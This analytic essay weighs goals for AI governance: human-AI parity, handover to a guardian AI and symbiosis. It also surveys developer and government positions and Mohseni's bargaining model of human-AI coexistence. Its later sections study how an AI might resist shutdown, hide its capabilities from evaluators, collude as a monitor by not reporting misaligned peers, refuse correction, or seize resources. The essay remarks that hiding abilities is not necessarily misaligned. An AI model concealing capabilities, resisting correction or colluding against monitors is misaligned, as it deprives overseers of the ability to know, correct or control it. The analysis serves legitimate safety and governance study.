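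A supporter of parity can reply that this objection compares parity with the wrong alternative. Parity would give weak AI agents more influence, but if agents are on course to hold 95% of all influence, it would reduce their share. This reply is convincing if AI is already ahead, but it gives people no reason to hand over influence early. A government can wait to grant agents rights until they prove trustworthy, and it may be unable to take back rights it grants before then.

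Even if every AI agent is trustworthy, the ability to copy them makes political equality difficult. Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have pointed out that one person, one vote breaks down when a mind can copy itself at will. If it cost $2 to run a copy for long enough to cast a vote, the supporters of a candidate who was five million votes behind could close the gap without persuading anyone, for about $10 million.

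Every obvious fix gives up part of the idea of equality. A law could make copies share their original's vote, so that each of 1,000 copies had a thousandth of a vote. That would stop people from buying elections, but a copy that had lived its own life for 20 years would still count for almost nothing. Alternatively, a constitution could give half of the votes to people and half to AI agents, however many there were. The two populations would then have equal power, but if there were 80 billion agents and eight billion people, each person's vote would count ten times as much as an agent's. A constitution could also require the consent of both groups for important laws. That would protect each group from the other, but it would cause deadlock whenever they disagreed.

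AI agents may also have no claim to equality. If they have no experiences or interests, giving them less power than people doesn't wrong them. Parity could still be useful to people. Governments divide power among courts, ministries and parliaments to protect citizens, not for the sake of the institutions. But this reason supports only an upper limit on AI's power, because it gives no grounds for thinking that a world in which people had 90% of the influence and AI had 10% would be worse than one with parity.

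Whether AI has moral status therefore affects what kind of parity makes sense. If it has none, parity is at most an upper limit on AI's power. If some AI agents are like Emma, the imaginary AI with a mind like an ordinary adult's, parity is also the minimum power that people owe them. A society that was unsure could adopt the upper limit first and give AI some protection against cruelty without giving it half the votes.

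### Should people want a wise guardian?

The most ambitious objection to parity is that people might live better under AI that is wiser than they are. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that this hope is common among people who build AI in San Francisco. They use the term "handover" for humanity entrusting its future to a superintelligent AI and living comfortably under its care. Teslo reports that the writer Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. According to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), Teslo estimates, without a survey, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

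Political philosophers have long discussed rule by wise guardians. Robert Dahl, whose critique Rost discusses, argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group of people has ever had. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, though its virtue would be much harder to verify. If Dahl's objection is only that people lack the knowledge and virtue to be guardians, an AI with enough of both would answer it.

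#### The humans who served ants

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses a thought experiment to examine whether AI should be our servant or guardian. Suppose ants had arranged for humans to serve their interests. Conitzer writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans living under different arrangements, and asks whether the ants could call each arrangement a success. He assumes that every arrangement is technically possible, and leaves aside whether the humans ought to be free.

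The first humans are simple servants who build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In later memoirs humans learn about infectious disease, but their instructions stop them from using much of what they know, and the colonies still collapse. Some may only give advice, and no ant can understand advice about a fungus. Others may only act in ways that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug.

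Servants with more freedom can be worse. In one memoir, the humans who serve the ants get their greatest satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants can't object to the farms because they can't understand what a farm is.

Conitzer's last two memoirs are closer to guardianship. In one, humans may do anything except alter what is sacred to the ants, such as the structure of the ant hill. The humans cover other planets with laboratories, watch for new diseases and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants are safe but know nothing about this. They also never leave the Earth, though they might have liked to live elsewhere in slightly different hills.

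In the other memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would want to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council is divided about this, and nobody can ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

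This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a guardian to give people what they want, only more competently. If the gap is wide enough, people will have no wishes about many of the choices that matter most, so the guardian will have to act on its own. Conitzer thinks people could be more comfortable with this if moral realism were true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong that a superintelligent AI could discover. Even then, people might not like what it found. Conitzer asks whether they would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that turned out to be the right thing to do.

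The ants would have fared badly under parity too, because humans with no more understanding than ants couldn't have stopped the fungus. Unlike ants, people can do science, so parity might delay their progress rather than prevent it. Suppose AI far beyond human ability would cure a disease in five years, while people working with AI at their own level would need 25. If the disease kills 500,000 people a year, ten million more people would die under parity.

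That would be a very great loss of life, but the faster route has risks too. Ten million people are one in 800 of the world's population, so if building the more capable AI raised the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800, it would kill more people on average than it saved, counting only people alive today. Such AI might also cure many other diseases, and saving more lives would raise that threshold. People who disagree about parity may therefore agree about the value of equality and disagree only about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

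Conitzer's analogy may also exaggerate the gap between AI and humans. If AI ended up only somewhat more capable than the most talented humans, people could still contribute to important decisions after a lot of study. Conitzer considers this unlikely because he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important.

#### What would people lose?

Teslo objects to handover even if it goes well, because people would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. Teslo also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI did all the work.

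A supporter of guardianship could answer that a wise AI would know how much people value running their own lives. It might leave them their towns, schools and elections, and step in only to prevent disasters. For many people this would feel much like freedom, but they would still be unfree by Pettit's definition, because the guardian could withdraw its permission for them to govern themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that matters if the guardian never does so. People who care about who has the final say would still reject the arrangement, even if those who care only about how people's lives go could accept it.

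Consent would help justify an AI guardian, but it has limits. If 70% of adults voted for a guardian that nobody could later remove, their grandchildren would live under it without having had a vote. A guardian with a ten-year term would be easier to justify, as long as people could enforce the term.

Many who accept handover don't regard it as ideal. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. This is a reason to prefer a guardian to extinction, but it counts against parity only if parity is out of reach. In *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that the industry largely accepts such a future because people think it is inevitable,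 not because they agree that it is good.

### AI that nobody commands

Another proposal, which its supporters call "symbiosis", would make AI neither an obedient servant nor an equal. Their main worry is that obedient AI would let the few people it serves rule everyone else. They argue that AI with the wrong goals is mainly a danger during the transition, because the risk falls once engineers learn how to make AI obey, while obedient AI remains dangerous for as long as it exists. If the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% a year, the chance of at least one such misuse in a century is 63%.

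Under symbiosis, AI would promote human welfare and respect people's rights, but no individual or group could command it. It would be more like a university that sets its own academic standards, or a constitutional court that refuses a prime minister's orders, than an employee. It might also develop harmless preferences of its own, for example about how cities grow, and people would accommodate some of them in return for its help.

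Symbiosis differs from parity because it restricts whom AI obeys, not how powerful AI is. A symbiotic AI could be a thousand times as capable as people and control most of the world's computing power. The proposal therefore addresses the danger of rule by a few people but does much less about domination by AI. Calling the AI a constitutional court is also a little too reassuring, because a court depends on other people to carry out its judgments, and a country can eventually appoint new judges. AI that resisted every attempt at a takeover might also resist a legitimate correction, so it would have to distinguish a would-be dictator from a parliament with a good reason to change it, even though both might present the same official documents.

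It is also hard to decide when to make AI independent. If companies build obedient AI first and plan to make it independent later, the people who control it will have to give up the most useful thing they own. If companies try to build independent AI from the start, they can't rely on its obedience to correct it when they get its goals wrong.

### How would each goal settle a dispute?

The goals often lead to the same behaviour, so an example in which they conflict is more informative. Suppose an AI predicts that a dam would save 200 lives over the next 50 years. The valley's residents would lose their homes, and they vote against the dam.

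| Goal for AI | What happens to the dam | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The AI doesn't build it | People make avoidable mistakes, or a few of them control the AI |
| Shared values | The AI builds it if it concludes that people would agree after enough reflection | The AI is wrong about what they would conclude |
| Increasing human power | The AI compares the options that people would gain and lose | The AI leaves out options that matter, or gains power over people along the way |
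| Parity | Residents and AI agents have to reach an agreement | Deadlock, or a bad bargain with agents whose goals are wrong |
| Symbiosis | The AI follows its own public principles, whatever any one leader orders | People can't correct bad principles |
| Guardianship | The AI builds it | People have no say, even if they are right |

Human control is the only goal in the table under which the residents' vote settles the matter, and only if the residents control the AI. If a minister in the capital controls it, the dam may go ahead. Shared values and guardianship can look identical to the residents, since in both cases an AI decides that the dam is for the best. But an AI with shared values is bound by what people would think after reflection, although according to Conitzer this becomes harder to determine as the gap in understanding grows.

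The human-power objective would give weight to both the residents' homes and the lives of people downstream. One clear advantage it has over parity is that it aims directly at what people can achieve. Weakening AI could narrow the power gap without helping anyone.

Parity is the oddest fit for this dispute because, while the residents want to keep their homes, it isn't clear what the AI agents want or whom they would bargain for. If they speak for the people downstream, the dispute is between two groups of people, and equality between people and AI is irrelevant. If they want the dam for their own reasons, parity gives them a say that human control would deny them. Parity therefore makes most sense when AI agents have interests of their own, or when they are so capable that people can no longer expect them to obey.

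A society could change its goal over time or pursue more than one at once. It could keep AI under human control while AI's values are uncertain and give it more independence later. It could also limit AI's total power while developers try to give it good values, so that people have some protection if the developers fail.

### What do developers and governments aim at?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government all emphasise human control, though they differ in how much they would let AI act independently. None of them has announced parity as a goal.

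In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. It also wants Claude to have good values of its own, so that it would behave well even if oversight failed. Anthropic expects to let AI act more independently as trust grows, but is wary of giving it high-stakes power that people could not take back. The constitution leaves open how the balance between human control and shared values should change.

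That openness became controversial in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

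Castro rightly distinguishes the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making. But gradual disempowerment can begin with machines taking over more of that work.

Critics disagree about how much Amodei's statement settles. Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the statement consistent with Amodei's public record and calls the original report uncharitable, since people already let AI make some decisions. He objects that the leading companies reject handover without having a better plan. He thinks every alternative to handover he knows of would be worse or would collapse, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

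OpenAI has come closer to discussing power in relative terms. Its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' above users'. It also states that humanity should be in control of how AI is used and shaped. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

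Under the limits described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. This resembles a human-power objective with a weak form of parity added, because it would restrict the gap in capability even if people were gaining too. But it would still allow AI to be well ahead of people, and because it would limit only capability, an AI just below the threshold could own a thousand companies.

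OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be convenient for comparing models with each other, but it is a poor measure for comparing them with people. Language models already predict text better than people do, and that is little evidence of who would win an election or a lawsuit. Constantin adds that OpenAI hasn't proposed where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is close to the concern about comparability.

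On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

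Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. This goes further than control of individual systems, because it concerns who controls them. The four guardrails are less specific about who that should be, so a government could respect them all while its citizens lost influence over the government.

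## Would a balance of power with far more capable AI last?

Even if governments limit AI's power now, people may one day live alongside far more capable AI systems. A hopeful view is that this need not be dangerous, because unequal parties can live in peace if they trade and obey the same laws. Luxembourg could never defeat Germany in a war, but the two trade every day, and the average Luxembourger is richer than the average German.

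### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI agents should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, in order to protect people rather than AI.

Today an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

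Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off, because it has little to lose. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because no court would remain to enforce it if one side destroyed the other.

Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order the buyer to pay. In the example, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, compared with the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. But an attack can succeed only once, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than it could have by attacking. The AI also now has property and customers to lose, so fines and bans begin to deter it.

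These numbers are not adjusted for impatience, which makes later trades worth less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general only mean that more trades were needed before peace was worth more than attacking. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the value of a surprise attack. In this example, peace is worth more only if the value of trade falls by less than 0.06% each time. Larger trades would make peace easier to sustain, and any doubt about whether trade will continue would make it harder.

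Two sides may fight even when trade is worth more than war, because each prefers to cooperate if the other will, but to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AI rights early, while it is still weak. People would give up some of the value of AI's work, and this sacrifice would make their peaceful intentions believable. The proposal conflicts with the case for waiting until AI agents have proved trustworthy. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably withdraw the rights if AI did something terrible, which assumes that people would still be able to.

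Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds that AI agents with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips.

The economist Robin Hanson puts even more weight on law. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes him as holding that a law all parties accept matters most. People could then live on income from what they own, much as pensioners do. AI systems might have their own reason to respect such a law, because each model will become obsolete when a better one appears and could then lose its property in a society that takes from the old and weak.

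#### Where trade stops working

People can trade only if they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which does every job better than people. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need its chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it will want the energy that keeps people alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

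They also exclude AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them. They think AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point, able to win so quickly and with so little loss that people couldn't even destroy the things it wanted.

To keep AI from reaching that point, Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AI agents to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons and political influence. They also advise against giving AI a right to privacy or to copy itself freely. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make it risky for AI to attack people, and so might a system that could wreck the production of advanced chips in an emergency, though someone could trigger that system by mistake. The peace through trade that they propose therefore needs a balance of power as well as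 courts.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni asks what happens to people if that balance is lost without a war. The paper compares a peaceful agreement with life before AI, whereas earlier work on bargaining between people and AI mostly compared peace with conflict.

Suppose a shopkeeper earns $100 a day until a supermarket opens next door and takes most of her customers. On her own she would now earn $40, so she accepts the supermarket's offer of $50 a day to run its bakery counter. Both sides gain from the deal, but she earns half of what she did before the supermarket came. Bargaining guarantees her only her disagreement point, which is the $40 she would get if bargaining failed, and not her baseline, which is the $100 she used to earn.

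In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and people's share is x. Their well-being is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their well-being is about 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 4. People then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 4 × 0.25 is also 1.

Five other quantities describe the relationship:

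- Capability (κ) is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence (θ) is the fraction of its output the AI could still produce if people stopped cooperating.
- The cost of conflict is what each side loses if bargaining fails. For people (δ) it is a fraction of their old well-being, and for the AI (γ) it is a fraction of the most it could produce.
- Bargaining power (p) covers other advantages, such as patience and speed.
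- Alignment (α) is the weight the AI gives to people's well-being instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1.

In Mohseni's model, people cooperate only if they receive some minimum share, which supports their labour and institutions. Mohseni infers each side's goals from what it reliably does, so the model doesn't assume that AI is conscious.

### How much leverage would people need?

An AI that is 90% independent and doesn't care about people at all could produce 100 units with all the resources and people's full cooperation. If it leaves people a quarter of the resources, it produces 75. Without people, it would produce 90. It will accept the deal only if people can make it lose more than 15 units when bargaining fails, so γ must be greater than 0.15.

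In general, the AI will leave people a share x only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is people's combined leverage, which is what the AI would lose without their help plus the losses they can impose on it.

Leaving people as well off as they were is a much weaker condition than parity. With a quarter of the resources, people would have one-third as much as the AI. Mohseni doesn't calculate what an equal split would require, but the same condition implies that people's combined leverage would have to exceed 0.5.

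| AI's independence | Cost people must be able to impose to match their old well-being (x = 0.25) | Cost they must be able to impose for an equal split (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | None |
| 60% | None | Above 0.10 |
| 90% | Above 0.15 | Above 0.40 |
| 100% | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 |

To get an equal split with a fully independent AI, people would have to be able to destroy more than half of what it could produce. Even then they wouldn't have full parity, because a more capable AI could do more with its half.

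The condition does not include the AI's capability. An AI that was a million times as capable as people but still relied on them for 60% of its output could be better off leaving them half of the resources. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable it is.

Capability matters indirectly, because γ is damage as a fraction of the AI's output. Damage of 15 units is 15% of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 1.5% if the AI can produce 1,000. People would have to be able to cause ten times as much damage to keep the same leverage.

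Peace that rests on this threat also leaves the AI with a reason to look for ways to disarm people. In the example, it gets 75 units but could have 90 if people didn't exist.

Enough leverage makes a good deal for people possible but does not guarantee it. An AI could be unable to produce anything without people and still have almost all the bargaining power. If people would lose half of their old well-being in a breakdown, they will accept any deal that leaves them with slightly more than the other half, and the AI needs to offer no more than that. As long as people keep working for so little, their well-being will be about 0.32 instead of 0.63.

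### How much would AI have to care?

If a fully independent AI has nothing to fear from people, only its alignment can keep them as well off as before. Suppose its capability is 10, and it gives weight α to human well-being and 1 − α to its own goal. Leaving people a quarter of the resources reduces its progress toward its own goal by 2.5 units and gives people 0.63 units of well-being. It will do so only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × 2.5, so α must be above 0.80.

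| AI's capability | Minimum alignment under any bargaining rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The requirement rises because a more capable AI gives up more when it leaves resources to people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour likewise gives up more income by spending an afternoon with her grandmother than a waiter who earns $15 an hour does.

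Mohseni warns that the figures depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff, so nobody could test a real AI for an alignment of 0.98. The upward trend holds whatever the units, and it looks less forbidding when alignment is expressed as a ratio. At a capability of 10, the AI must give people's well-being about four times as much weight as its own goal, and at 100 about 40 times as much. "Nearly perfect alignment" therefore means that the AI's concern for people has to grow in proportion to its capability.

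The AI must also care about people's well-being, but training might teach it to care about something measurable, such as how satisfied people say they are. If that measure captures only half of each change in their well-being, a nominal alignment of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.82.

### Promises and hidden abilities

The shift from AI that needs people to AI that doesn't would cause trouble before it was complete. Suppose people now receive 40 units of income a year and AI systems receive 60. If development continues, total income will rise to 1,000, but AI will be strong enough to leave people only 10. People would be better off halting development, though both sides would then miss out on the extra 900. The AI systems could promise people 100 to let development continue, but people would have no reason to believe them, because nothing would force the AI systems to keep the promise once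 they were stronger.

Political scientists use this kind of commitment problem to explain some wars, in which a declining country attacks because it expects worse terms later. Mohseni proves that if AI could bind itself in advance, people would halt it only when halting was the best available outcome. The agreement would have to keep binding AI that might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni thinks it has the best chance if people make it while they still have leverage.

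Partial alignment can make the problem worse. One of Mohseni's examples covers many possible futures, which differ in how independent the AI becomes and how well it bargains. With no alignment, people wastefully halt development in 65% of them. With an alignment of 0.8, they do so in 86%, because a kinder AI gives people a better deal now and therefore more to lose. Wasteful halts disappear only when alignment is above about 0.995.

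Peace through trade has a similar weakness. Salib and Goldstein note that it depends on trade having no fixed end. If both sides could foresee the year AI would stop needing people, each might want to attack shortly before then, and before the other did. Uncertainty about how long AI will need people could therefore help keep the peace.

To halt development in time, people would also have to know how capable AI has become. Suppose an AI values staying in operation at 100, loses 5 by hiding its abilities, and is caught by evaluators in 80% of attempts. Hiding works one time in five, so it gains the AI 20 on average, more than the 5 it loses. Mohseni shows that every highly capable AI will hide if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and if such systems are rare enough that people let apparently weak ones continue. An AI that wants to cure diseases has the same reason to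 hide as one that wants to rule, so an AI that conceals its abilities isn't necessarily misaligned.

This result assumes that even an aligned AI highly values staying in operation. An AI that was content to let people stop it would have no reason to hide. Still, the result is a good argument against rules that halt AI for capability alone. OpenAI's proposed limits would be less exposed to this problem, since a company could go past a threshold by showing that it had enough safeguards.

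### Which AI systems would spread?

So far we have treated the AI as a single party with fixed goals. In practice, developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the population can change even if no individual system does.

Some AI systems might leave a quarter of their resources to people while others, the misaligned ones, keep everything. Mohseni shows that if systems with more resources spread faster, the misaligned ones will take over unless they lose at least a quarter of their resources to penalties on average. A penalty can be anything that sets them back, such as a fine, a developer's decision to retire them or the loss of customers.

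Suppose monitors catch 90% of misaligned systems and take half of what they have. The average penalty is 45%, so the misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, some of them will be misaligned too, and they won't report the others. The share of misaligned systems then has a tipping point:

tipping point = 1 − (share left to people ÷ average penalty when all monitors are honest)

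Here the tipping point is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or about 44% of systems misaligned. If 30% are misaligned, the average penalty is about 32% and the misaligned systems don't take over, but at 60% the penalty falls to 18% and they do. Better concealment lowers the tipping point. If honest monitors caught only 60% of misaligned systems, it would be about 17%, and if they caught fewer than half, even a single misaligned system could start a takeover. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

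One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people. If it uses its resources to support them, other AI systems that care a little about people can leave that work to it and keep their own resources. It then grows more slowly than they do, and its share of the world's resources shrinks.

All of this assumes that AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster. At present, developers decide which models to copy, largely based on what customers want, and customers rarely want an AI that keeps everything. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. The result becomes more relevant if AI systems come to own the computers they run on and decide how many copies of themselves to make.

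### Who would hold the leverage?

Even if AI depended heavily on people in general, most individuals might have no leverage over it. Suppose AI systems need a rare mineral that any of three countries could supply. However badly the AI systems need it, the countries will undercut one another until selling the mineral leaves them no better off than not selling it. They could get a better price only by acting together. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere.

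Chips and data centres are the obvious candidates. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the computing that AI depends on. Even if the AI isn't aligned at all, they stay above their old standard of living until it is about 92% independent. To do the same, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent, and 0.96 when it is 90% independent.

The gap comes partly from Mohseni's assumption that the majority bargains less well and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would not need the AI to be aligned when the AI was half independent. But the assumption seems reasonable for people who can easily replace one another as workers. Control over computing might therefore preserve a balance between AI and humanity as a whole while leaving most people dependent on the goodwill of the few who hold that control.

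### Mitochondria and horses

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. Some mutualisms between very unequal partners have lasted a long time, which might seem like good news for people. For example, mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago.

Mohseni thinks relationships between unequal partners last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes, for example, have moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which gave the host control over the mitochondria. And when a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do what it needed mitochondria for, it lost them altogether.

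Horses and mules worked on American farms and roads until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and their population fell by more than half. People still keep horses out of fondness, but their owners decide how many to breed and what happens to them. Humans in a similar position might live comfortably, as many pets do, but have little say over their future.

The replacement of horses by tractors is a poor guide to what people would do if AI could replace them, because people can see a replacement coming and change the terms on which it arrives. Horses didn't design the tractor, own the farms or vote on whether to allow it. The comparison is better evidence for a narrower point, that centuries of being useful don't protect the weaker partner once something else does the job.

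### Could growth or law protect people anyway?

AI may make the economy so large that supporting people would take only a tiny share of it. Barnett has raised this objection, and as Mohseni describes it, an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who only want to consume. If AI made resources 1,000 times as productive in human hands, instead of four times, people would need only 0.1% of them to be as well off as before. Even a fully independent AI would leave them that much if a breakdown would reduce its potential output by more than 0.1%.

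Mohseni replies that growth makes people easier to satisfy but doesn't give an uncaring AI a reason to satisfy them. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can only reduce the amounts so far. The reply is correct, but the objection still changes the outlook a great deal, because very little leverage might be enough to give the AI a reason. That depends on whether people's needs shrink faster than the losses they can impose on it.

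However, growth does not help with parity. Parity means having half of the resources, whatever the total, so it requires combined leverage above 0.5 no matter how productive people become.

An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone, as people leave most jellyfish alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before. But AI could harm people without attacking them, for instance by outbidding them for land and electricity if it wants those things.

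Hanson's answer was that law can protect people who have no strength of their own. But if human police can no longer restrain AI, another AI system or a constraint built into the AI itself must enforce the law. Mohseni points out that people then depend on the enforcer's goals, which is the alignment problem again.

AI systems might enforce property law because they need it to deal with one another, and people could benefit from this even if no AI cared about them. But people would be safe only as long as AI systems couldn't easily make an exception for humans. States have often made such exceptions, protecting their own citizens' property while seizing that of foreigners.

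### Which results depend on the assumptions?

Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. Korinek and Suh's model of automation describes one way this could happen, and robots that can build chips and power stations would remove another reason for AI to need people. But new tasks that only people can do might keep appearing. If s is 4, trade alone could leave people at least as well off as before, as long as the AI was less than 75% independent.

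Most of the results also treat AI as one party. If several AI systems competed for people's help, they would raise their offers. Mohseni calculates that the offers would stop rising at 1 − θ, or 10% of the resources when AI is 90% independent, because people's help would be worth no more than that to the winner. Copies of one model might not compete at all. People's help could be worth more if AI systems split into hostile camps of similar strength, since even a weak ally can decide a close contest, but people would then be living in the middle of a conflict between AI systems.

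The claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned also depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable, meaning that as it becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to it compared with what the same unit is worth to people. If people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the last column of the alignment table would stay at 0.40 instead of rising to 0.99.

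Mohseni tested this assumption with 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. Each was solved twice, once with goals whose value to the AI grows with its capability and once with goals whose value doesn't:

| What keeps people above their old well-being | Value grows with capability | Value doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 36.8% of cases | 36.8% of cases |
| Alignment below 0.9 | 21.1% | 63.2% |
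| Alignment of 0.9 or more | 42.1% | 0% |

These percentages show which conclusions are sensitive to the AI's goals. They are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose. Nearly perfect alignment is no longer needed, but trade fails in exactly the same cases, and people then still need some alignment. The results about bargaining power, broken promises, hidden abilities and who holds the leverage don't require insatiable goals either.

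Even in the second set of runs, the AI always gains something from extra resources. An AI that could get enough resources to be satisfied would be much easier to live with. If it had no use for more than 40% of the world's resources, it would lose nothing by leaving people the other 60%, and people wouldn't need leverage over it, or need it to care about them, to have an equal share. This might be the most promising route to lasting parity in resources, but selection could work against it. An AI that stops acquiring resources when it has enough leaves more for systems that never stop, and those would spread faster.

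People may also want to be able to correct AI. Mohseni shows that this requires some alignment even if the AI's goals are limited, because correction could change those goals. Suppose people value control as much as consumption and the AI is already achieving its goal completely. If full human control would lead to a correction half the time, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept it. If it would always lead to one, the AI needs at least 0.67. The more reliably human control leads to correction, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it. An AI that would willingly leave people half of everything might still refuse to let them change it.

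## What would it take to bring rough equality about?

People wouldn't have to rely on AI accepting correction if its power never grew far beyond theirs. Governments and companies could keep AI and people close in power by holding back AI's capability, raising people's capability, or limiting the rights and resources that AI can use. Each option requires sacrifices, and someone gains by leaving them to others.

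### Holding AI back

AI companies have begun to say they want to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

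Slowing AI development doesn't produce equality. If AI's lead over people doubles every year, halving the pace of development means the lead doubles every two years. For rough equality to last, development would have to stop at some level, or continue only as fast as people's own abilities grow.

Companies could adopt such a limit themselves, but each would gain by breaking it. The independent evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company that stopped for six months while a rival carried on would fall behind by what used to be a year of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. Anyone enforcing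 a limit would need access to such evidence.

The leading company might welcome a limit for selfish reasons, since a freeze would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace while Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public. Government is the natural alternative, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, along with competition and the pursuit of profit. The White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this concern by arguing that American rules would slow China too, because the American models Chinese companies draw on would be less capable, and that the rules could later grow into an international agreement.

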